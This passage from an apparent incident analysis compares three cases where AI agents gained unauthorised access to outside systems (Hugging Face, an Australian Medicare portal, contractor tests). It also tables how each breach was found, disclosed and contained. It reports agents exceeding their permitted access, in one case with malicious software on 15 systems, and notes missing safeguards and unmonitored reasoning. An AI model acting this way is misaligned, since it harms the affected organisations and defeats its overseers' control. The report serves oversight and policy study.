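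None of the known incidents was a catastrophe, but this is weak evidence that future incidents won't be. Even 30 independent incidents without a catastrophe would not rule out a chance of nearly 10 percent that the next one would be catastrophic, because at that rate 30 incidents would pass without a catastrophe about one time in twenty. The actual incidents provide even weaker evidence, because many involved the same developers and the same kinds of test. More capable models could also change the chance of a catastrophe.

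These cases also do not show how well governments would respond when ordinary containment has failed completely. Australian officials investigated and prepared new rules, but they heard of the breach only after there was nothing left to stop. No government is known to have ordered a developer to shut down an agent in any of the three cases.

### The cases compared

Lax conditions around powerful models contributed to all of these failures. The cases differ more in how people discovered them and how soon the affected organisations could protect themselves.

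| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Contractors' and similar tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Underlying fragility** | Impossible tasks, reduced safeguards and no monitoring of the models' reasoning | An internal agent without the usual safeguards, and an outdated website | Wrongly configured tests at Anthropic, and a contractor that several developers shared |
| Unauthorised access | July 11–13 | June 19 in Australia, June 18 in the US | From April at Anthropic, and in May at Google |
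| Discovery | Hugging Face found the intrusion that week, and OpenAI linked it to its agents on July 20 | OpenAI had recorded it by August 12 | Unclear |
| Notice to those affected | July 20 | September 10 | Unclear |
| Public disclosure | July 16 by Hugging Face, July 21 by OpenAI | September 24 by the Australian government | July 30 by Anthropic |
| **Loss containment** | Hugging Face closed the flaws and replaced credentials, and many agents' runs had ended on July 12 | The portal was separate from patient records | Limited in at least one case, where malicious software ran on 15 systems |
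| **Freedom to respond** | OpenAI could stop the agents but did not know about the attack, while Hugging Face knew but could only defend itself | Only OpenAI knew until September 10, after which the agency could repair its server | Developers could suspend testing, and Anthropic announced on August 31 that it had done so |
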